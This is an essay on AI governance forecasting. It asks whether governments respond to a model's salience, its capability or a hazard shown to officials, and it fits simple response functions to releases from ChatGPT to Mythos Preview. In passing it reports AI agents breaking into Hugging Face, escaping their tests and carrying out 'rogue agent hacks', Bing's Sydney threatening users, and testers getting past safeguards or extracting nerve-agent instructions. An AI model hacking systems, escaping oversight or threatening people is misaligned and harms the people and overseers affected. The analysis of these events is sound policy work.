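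The press covered the rating, and Fortune (2025) joked that the agent could book travel and "just maybe, build a biological weapon". Transformer's newsletter the next day, *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, also covered that week's AI policy news from Washington. Nvidia's chief executive said the administration had approved sales of the company's chips to China. The administration was preparing its AI Action Plan, and the Defense Department awarded four AI companies, including OpenAI, contracts of $200 million each. A few members of Congress talked about superintelligence or losing control of AI, but the newsletter does not connect their remarks with the rating.

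Neither OpenAI's rating nor Anthropic's safeguards seem to have led to a new law or order. The rating also soon became routine. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating three weeks later, and by August 2026 it was also treating new models as High in cybersecurity.

Government testers were useful despite the lack of new rules. Britain's AI Security Institute found seven general ways to get around the agent's safeguards, and OpenAI fixed them before release. In Transformer's view, this was the first time a government body had directly made a model safer. The fixes were a delayed benefit of the alarm of 2023, which had led Britain to create the institute.

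Other developers did not react to similar capabilities in the same way. A week before OpenAI's launch, xAI released Grok 4, one of the strongest models at the time, without publishing any safety information. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outside testers then got detailed instructions for making nerve agents from it. A forecaster could not have predicted both companies' conduct from test scores alone.

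### Withholding a model and delaying the next one

Anthropic's decision not to offer Mythos Preview to the public in April 2026 is the clearest case of a developer responding to capability. Anthropic said the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it wanted its partners to fix those flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Its weapons threshold cannot explain the decision, since the danger was hacking. The company later added extra safeguards to Claude Fable 5 before launching it more widely, roughly as an if-then commitment would require.

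Incidents had a stronger effect that summer. In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The White House accord, which was less demanding of the companies, came at the end of September.

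Employees also pressured their companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI research done by AI. It said that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the statement with the pauses. The incidents are a simpler explanation, since both companies cited them, but the statement may have made it easier for executives to accept the drawbacks of pausing.

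In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could do. The break-in did little damage, but Amodei feared that a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

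Amodei also wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from the extra time. If he held that view in 2023, greater capability persuaded him to slow down in 2026 after public alarm had not. But Amodei is a competitor describing his own consistency, and Anthropic was much smaller in 2023 and had more to lose competitively by slowing down.

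On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment and related work.

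*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. This may be true of this decision, but the delay was part of a policy of slowing down that he had justified in September partly by an incident.

Anthropic also had political and commercial reasons to look careful. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, as calls for new restrictions were growing in Washington. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this, but it would not explain why the company moved so many people to other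 work.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect can be this much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the company can presumably start the later run with better methods.

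Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company continues the practice while AI is speeding up AI research. He expects it would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the promise far from adequate and compares it to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

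### Who decides when a threshold has been crossed?

The claim that developers responded to capability and governments to salience has large exceptions on both sides. The race among developers after ChatGPT followed demand from users and customers, while the American order of June 2026 followed the disclosure of what Mythos could do. The claim best fits one part of developers' behaviour, the safeguards that some companies attach to their own models.

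Even there, the difference may be partly because developers find out first. They test a model before anyone else has it, so they can respond to its capabilities before the public can notice them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei instead blames the slowness of politics. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. But the response to Mythos suggests that governments can act quickly when somebody tells them clearly what a model can do.

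A more serious objection is that companies write their own thresholds, decide whether a model has crossed them, and can change them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and observes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race while its chief executive called for the race to slow down.

Anthropic used this discretion when it tested Opus 4. The company asked the model to write a program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file, to help rule out the ability to do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The cutoff for concern was success in 20% of attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46, or about 33%, and Anthropic concluded that the test was too easy to still be valid. It had a reasonable case, because the model solved only about 17 of 42 problems in a broader set, where the cutoff was half.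 Crossing this capability threshold would also have changed little, since it mainly required security measures that Opus 4 was getting anyway. But a company has a good deal of control over how it responds to its models' capabilities if it can drop a test after a model passes it.

In the biological cases, both companies chose to be more careful than their evidence strictly required. The precautions were a fairly small burden, however. Both companies still released their products, and Anthropic expected its new filters to affect a narrow range of traffic and add only moderate computing costs. Anthropic also said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. A result that required a company to hold back a profitable model for a year would test these commitments much more.

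Outside evaluators could make it harder for companies to interpret the rules in their own favour. Anthropic has begun giving some of them access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments and report incidents. They can tell the public if Anthropic breaks its policy, but Anthropic still sets the policy.

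## Should a response function take salience or capability as its input?

Neither salience nor capability alone predicts well what governments do. The record since 2022 better fits a third input, which is danger that someone has demonstrated to officials, scaled by how willing the government in office is to regulate. What governments should respond to is a separate question. A government that ignores a dangerous model because nobody has heard of it may be acting predictably and still be making a serious mistake.

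### What forecasters have assumed

The most explicit response function in AI forecasting describes investment. Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy published in January 2023, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. In the model, investment grows faster once investors "wake up" to AI's potential, which Davidson sets at the point when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The labour and equipment going into chip research then grow by about 17% a year, up from about 4%, and the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a limit.

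This rule is based on the level of capability, but the reason for it is attention. Davidson expects impressive demonstrations or revenue from AI products to attract investment, and says he does not model either in detail. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that reviewed the model later in 2023, reports that he guessed wake-up would come around 2034, which already seemed much too late. It also says the model uses a single date for convenience, since investors wake up gradually. Davidson thought that AI could automate less than 1% of tasks when he wrote, so if ChatGPT woke investors up, it did so far below his threshold.

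*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation could change the economy, does not model a wake-up. An imaginary planner chooses investment to make future consumption as valuable as possible, and in the basic version the planner foresees everything, so no release can come as a surprise. An optional part lets investors' beliefs change as they see what AI can do, but the model has no government that becomes more cautious. Epoch AI left even rules against automating particular occupations, such as law, to future versions.

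In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for over 20 years, doubted that any event would make people agree to act. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. People stay put because they look at one another and see calm faces.

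Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but that it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects the signs of advanced AI to be like smoke, with some respected expert always able to explain them away.

The events of 2023 count against a broad reading of Yudkowsky's claim, since the Bletchley declaration showed that worrying about advanced AI had become respectable. But he said only that there would be no agreement that general AI was close. There was none in August 2025, when the White House's AI adviser took GPT-5 as a sign that it was not close. The response to Mythos needed only a small number of officials, which suggests that governments can take modest steps without such agreement.

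Other people put their hopes in a warning shot. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so people can take a near miss as proof that the danger is real or that it was overblown. Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in early 2023. Microsoft treated the threats as a bug to patch, and many users found them funny. People were used to such behaviour by the time later models showed something similar.

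If Gwern is right, a forecaster can't simply use "warning shots" as an input to a response function, because whether an incident counts as one depends on how people respond to it, and the response is what the forecaster is trying to predict.

### Did rules tighten as capability grew?

Some people who worried about AI risk had often assumed that society would fail to react to the arrival of dangerous AI. The reaction in 2023 made them more hopeful. They now expected governments to adopt broad safety rules as companies released more powerful systems, and to tighten and extend them as capability rose and the public grew more afraid. This is a response function with capability as its main input, and there are now three years of evidence on it.

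The prediction failed in the United States in 2025, when the federal government removed rules while capability rose faster than before. Deregulation was not limited to the United States. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes governments as pursuing it in the name of innovation and competitiveness, and quotes a critic's warning that the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposed set of amendments, would "let loose unsafe AI systems". The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendments had entered into force and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

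The prediction is more accurate over a longer period. Developers of advanced models have legal duties in the EU, California and New York that did not exist in 2022, and polls show that people are worried. The hopeful forecasters were right to expect public attention and more rules, though not a steady tightening. Many of them were thinking about the 2030s, so it is too early to say they were wrong about where regulation will end up.

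The weak step in their forecast was expecting AI to improve *noticeably*, which would give people time to get to know the risks. But after GPT-4, large gains became hard for most people to notice, so even this capability-based forecast depended on salience.

### Four candidate functions

Let *R* be the size of the response to a release. Each function below calculates *R* by multiplying one input by *k*, a constant that sets the scale, and by *q*, the government's political receptivity. A government as willing to regulate AI as President Biden's was in 2023 has a *q* of 1, and a less willing one has a lower *q*.

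1. Capability level: *R* = *q* × *k* × *C*, where *C* is how capable the model is.
2. Capability change: *R* = *q* × *k* × Δ*C*, where Δ*C* is the gain over the previous model.
3. Salience: *R* = *q* × *k* × *S*, where *S* is a stock of attention that each release tops up and that drains away in between.
4. Demonstrated hazard: *R* = *q* × *k* × *H*, where *H* is how serious a danger officials have been shown.

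In the town with the dangerous junction, the first council bases its rules on how fast the traffic is, the second on how much faster it has become, the third on how much people are talking about the junction, and the fourth on the near misses its own engineer has seen.

The salience function needs a second formula for the stock:

*S* = (*S* after the last release) × ½^(*m*/6) + *N* × *A* / 3

Here *m* is the number of months since the last release, and attention halves every six months. *N* is the novelty of the new release, and *A* is its reach, or how many people can try it. A model adds nothing if nobody can use it or if it seems like the last one. Dividing by 3 keeps the numbers on the same scale as the others.

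### Fitting five releases and predicting the sixth

The codes in the next table run from 0 to 3. They are illustrative, and another person would choose some of them differently.

The two capability columns come from METR's time horizons. The level is the number of doublings above GPT-3.5, rescaled so that Mythos Preview gets 3, and the change is the number of doublings since the previous model in METR's series, capped at 3. METR published no horizon for the agents of 2025, so they get the same codes as GPT-5. Reach is 3 for a free product, 1 for a paid one and 0 for one limited to chosen organisations.

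A hazard scores 1 if it is minor or disputed, 2 if experts whom officials trust call it serious, and 3 if officials can also check it themselves. A response scores 1 if national officials test or discuss the model without making anything new, 2 if they produce a measure that is voluntary for developers or lasts only weeks, and 3 if they impose a lasting duty on developers.

| Release | Level | Change | Novelty | Reach | Hazard | Receptivity | Actual response |
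|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| o1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| o3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Agents of 2025 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Mythos Preview | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | ½ | 2 |

ChatGPT scores 2 for response because Italy's order lasted about four weeks, and GPT-4 scores 3 because Biden's order required developers to report safety tests. Matching one order to each release is a simplification, since both releases influenced both orders.

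Under the salience function, most of the predicted response to GPT-4 comes from attention left over from ChatGPT. ChatGPT adds 3 × 3 / 3 = 3 units of attention to the stock. About 2.0 units are left when GPT-4 comes out three and a half months later, and GPT-4 adds 2 × 1 / 3, or about 0.7, bringing the stock to 2.7. With a *q* of 1 and a *k* of 0.9, the predicted response is 2.4, against an actual 3.

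The next table gives all the predictions. The values of *k* are 1 for level, 0.7 for change, 0.9 for salience and 1.5 for hazard. They were chosen by eye to fit the first five releases, without using Mythos Preview.

| Release | Actual | Level | Change | Salience | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3 |
| o1 | 1 | 2 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
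| o3 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Agents of 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Mythos Preview (predicted) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

The level function fails on the two releases that mattered most in 2023. It predicts no response to ChatGPT, a small one to GPT-4 and a larger one to o1 than to either. Its prediction for Mythos is fairly close, but only because it predicts a larger response to every more capable model. Under a single government, it cannot predict a smaller response to a more capable model, as happened with o1 after GPT-4.

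The change function's prediction is closer for GPT-4, but it predicts exactly the same response to o1 as to GPT-4. Measuring the gains on Epoch AI's index instead would make this failure worse.

Salience fits the first five releases much better than either measure of capability. Someone who had studied only 2022 to 2025 would have had good reason to choose salience, and would then have expected almost no reaction to Mythos.

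The hazard function does best on the first five events and on Mythos, but it needs the receptivity multiplier. If *q* is 1 throughout and *k* is refitted, the prediction for Mythos is about 4, which is off the scale. So in this example, the hazard explains why Washington acted at all, and the government in office explains why it chose a voluntary order. The function also works for the break-ins of summer 2026, which were not among the six events. They score 3 for hazard under the same government, so the prediction is again 2.3, and the White House accord that followed scores 2.

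A response function that takes capability as its input does a poor job of explaining the reaction to ChatGPT, which was large even though the dangers officials could see were fairly small. Some of that reaction had more to do with attention than with danger.

The results also depend on which governments count. The response column leaves out American states, but California's SB 53 put a lasting duty on developers in September 2025, after advisers had cited o1 and o3 as evidence of rapid progress. Crediting that law to o3 would raise o3's response from 1 to 3, and all four functions would then badly underestimate it. The law is left out because its origins predate both models, but someone who favoured the level function could reasonably object.

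### Salience inferred from the response

The salience function's failure on Mythos is too easy to repair. Mythos has a reach code of 0 because the public couldn't use the model. But the officials who made the decisions all knew about it, so perhaps its reach among them was 3. Changing the code to 3 raises the prediction from 0.1 to 1.5.

This is a reasonable idea, and the case for elite salience rests on it, but it requires evidence that Mythos was salient to officials. If the evidence is that they reacted so fast, the argument is circular, because it uses the response to prove the salience that is supposed to explain it. Any model that officials ignored would then count as not salient, so no case could show that the response function is wrong.

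To avoid this, a forecaster has to measure officials' attention separately from the measures they took, and preferably beforehand. The forecaster could use requests for briefings, or questions that legislators ask before anyone has proposed a rule. The hazard function's input, danger *as officials see it*, also has to be measured independently of the response. The evidence on Mythos meets this requirement reasonably well, since the Firefox team's figures for fixed bugs would have been impressive whatever Washington did. The receptivity multiplier meets it less well, because a *q* of ½ for the Trump administration is based mostly on its revocation of Biden's order, which was itself a response. A candidate's promises before the election would be a better basis.

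Even an independent measure of attention can mislead if it is taken after a policy response, because policy also creates attention. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) counted weekly discussions of these concerns. The weekly number of discussions about governance rose by about 17 when Biden signed his order, then began to fall by about one each week. A forecaster who measured salience in November 2023 would have partly measured publicity for the order.

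The same study found a jump of about 26 discussions a week at ChatGPT's launch and about three at GPT-4's. This difference supports novelty over capability less strongly than it appears to, because the GPT-4 estimate is very uncertain. Its p-value of 0.89 implies a margin of error of roughly 40 discussions either way, so GPT-4 could have had as large an effect as ChatGPT.

Opinion polls can measure salience without looking at policy. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI can analyse policy, includes a small study of 11 real measures. It uses polls to score the public salience of each subject from 0 to 1: about 0.85 for deepfakes and misinformation, 0.80 for scams, 0.56 for job losses and 0.55 for bias. Governments adopted all three measures that combined high salience with low cost to industry. Four of the five measures that experts favoured but that had low salience and high costs failed.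 Average salience was 0.68 for the adopted measures and 0.47 for the others.

This fits the many state laws on deepfakes, and it suggests that a good response function should include what a rule would cost the industry. With only 11 measures, though, one or two different choices could change the averages a lot. The polls date from 2024 and 2025, so for any measure adopted earlier, salience was measured after the decision. Because the study compares subjects rather than models, it can help predict that a deepfake law will pass, but not how officials will react to the next reasoning model.

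### Salience needs a forecast of its own

A response function that takes salience as its input would be of little use for predicting what governments will do in 2028, even if it explained their past responses perfectly, because nobody knows how much attention the models of 2028 will get. OpenAI's own staff badly underestimated ChatGPT's audience, so a forecast of regulation based on their guesses would have failed even with the right response function.

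Capability is easier to predict than salience, but its connection to what governments do is loose and less direct. Its trends have been regular enough that Wildeford could predict GPT-5's time horizon to within about 40 minutes. Which input is better depends partly on how far ahead the forecast looks. Current news coverage and the legislative calendar are informative about the next three months, but today's salience is almost useless for a five-year forecast. If salience has a half-life of six months, about a thousandth of it would be left by then.

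### Patents and search interest

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, tried to connect technical progress with public attention without using hand-picked codes. They took 7.1 million American patent documents from 2014 to 2023, used a classifier to sort the AI-related ones into eight fields, such as vision and speech, and dated each by when it became public. To measure public response, they combined Google searches for 20 AI-related terms into one monthly index. They then used a model to look for links in both directions between patents and searches.

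The links between searches and patents were weak. The model predicted patents less accurately when it included an effect of searches on them. Rafe and Das kept a link from patents to searches, but it contributed little to their forecasts for 2023. When they removed patent counts from the part of the model that predicts search interest, its typical error rose from 0.295 to 0.316, a change that could easily be chance.

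They also tested whether the relationship changed at well-known moments in 2022. For each month of that year, they checked whether separate models for the 12 months before and the 12 months after fitted the data better than a single model. Four months contained milestones: the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, a White House statement of principles on AI, and ChatGPT. The other eight, which had no such milestone, served as placebos. The evidence for a change was strongest for February, a placebo month, and ChatGPT's month ranked 11th out of 12. On average, the evidence was hardly any stronger for the milestone months than for the placebos.

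Rafe and Das's results don't show that ChatGPT left public interest in AI unchanged. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of November, so monthly search data could hardly show its effect before December, which Rafe and Das treated as a placebo. December ranked only ninth of the 12 months on the overall score, but that score combines patents with searches and is dominated by patents. On searches alone, December had the second-largest improvement, though all the improvements were tiny. Rafe and Das call the analysis exploratory and note that ten years of data from one country give it little statistical power.

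Patents are also a poor measure of what AI models can do. The American patent office normally publishes an application about 18 months after it is filed, so most of the inventions behind GPT-4 would not have appeared until near the end of the study or after it. AI companies also keep many of their best methods secret instead of patenting them. A patent count gives a minor improvement to a camera the same weight as a new way to train language models. The study is good evidence that the volume of AI patents doesn't drive public attention, but it doesn't test whether better models do. Testing that would require repeating the study with a measure such as Epoch AI's index.

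### What a forecaster can use

Six releases are very few, and they are not independent. The example above used five of them to choose a constant for each function, after guessing a half-life and a multiplier, and only one change of government separates the early cases from the late ones. Even the rate of surges in government activity over AI is hard to estimate. There have been about two in four years, in 2023 and 2026. If surges arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next year is 39%, but with only two events, the 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from 6% to 84%.

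A forecaster can still do better than picking one input by separately estimating when a particular danger will become possible, whether officials will see it demonstrated, and whether the government then in office will make a binding rule. Capability is useful for the first estimate because it follows a trend. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance that within three years a model can do some specific dangerous thing, a 50% chance that officials then get a demonstration they trust, and a 50% chance that the government responds with a binding rule. The chance of a rule by this route is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, whereas a forecaster who looked only at capability would have put it at 80%.

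Most of the disagreement should be about the middle estimate, which evidence can improve. This estimate should be higher for computer security than for persuasion or deception by AI, for the reasons that made Mythos so convincing to officials.

The forecast should treat public salience as a source of surprises. A forecaster can't predict when the next event like ChatGPT will come, but can run the forecast with and without one. Such an event should affect AI development and investment as well as regulation. ChatGPT alarmed Google into building chatbots faster, and Davidson's wake-up is an acceleration in investment. A model of AI risk in which public excitement leads only to caution leaves out this acceleration, which may be the larger effect.

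Finally, forecasters should specify which kind of response they are predicting. Salience is a reasonable guide to hearings and speeches over the following months. Binding rules depend more on receptivity, the cost to industry and whether a draft already exists. Some responses now need no new attention, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models apply automatically to each new model.

### What should governments respond to?

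Governments should base their responses on how likely a model is to do serious damage, how bad that damage would be, and whether a given measure would reduce the expected harm enough to justify its drawbacks. Salience is a poor guide to expected harm. Capability is a better one, though a more capable model with good safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one without them.

An if-then rule, like those some companies have adopted, would make the government's response depend on the danger, so a little-noticed release would get the same treatment as an equally dangerous famous one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) offers a looser version. It sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences to decide which need a rapid response, safeguards before release, long-term monitoring or only routine management. It recommends a fresh assessment when use of a system expands substantially,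 when the system enters high-impact settings or when similar incidents cluster. But it sets no numerical thresholds, which leaves officials free to decide that nothing has changed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) similarly matches measures to the stage a type of incident has reached, as health authorities do in a pandemic.

All of these rules need evidence, and some politicians want a lot of it before they act. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that waiting for conclusive evidence can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are much harder to measure than others. A long run without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those flights were partly why engineers neglected warnings.

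Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and weak evidence can be a good reason to delay it. Process regulation governs how developers do their work, for instance by requiring them to register large models, assess risks and report incidents. Weak evidence is a reason to adopt these rules quickly, because they produce the missing information. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures and consider the burden light, since major developers have already promised to take several of them.

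The distinction is persuasive, though Casper and colleagues make process rules sound a little too easy. They describe the risk of unnecessary paperwork as "practically negligible", which is truer for a company the size of OpenAI than for a small one covered by mistake because a threshold was badly drawn. Reports are also useless unless a regulator has the staff to read them. Companies may also resist disclosure because it could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues accept that it could, but reply that a democracy should not protect itself from information about what it is using.

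By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures and the United States just one, a public institute for testing AI. The United States had no general requirement that developers report serious incidents, so when AI agents broke out of their tests in the summer of 2026, the federal government had to rely largely on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to disclose.
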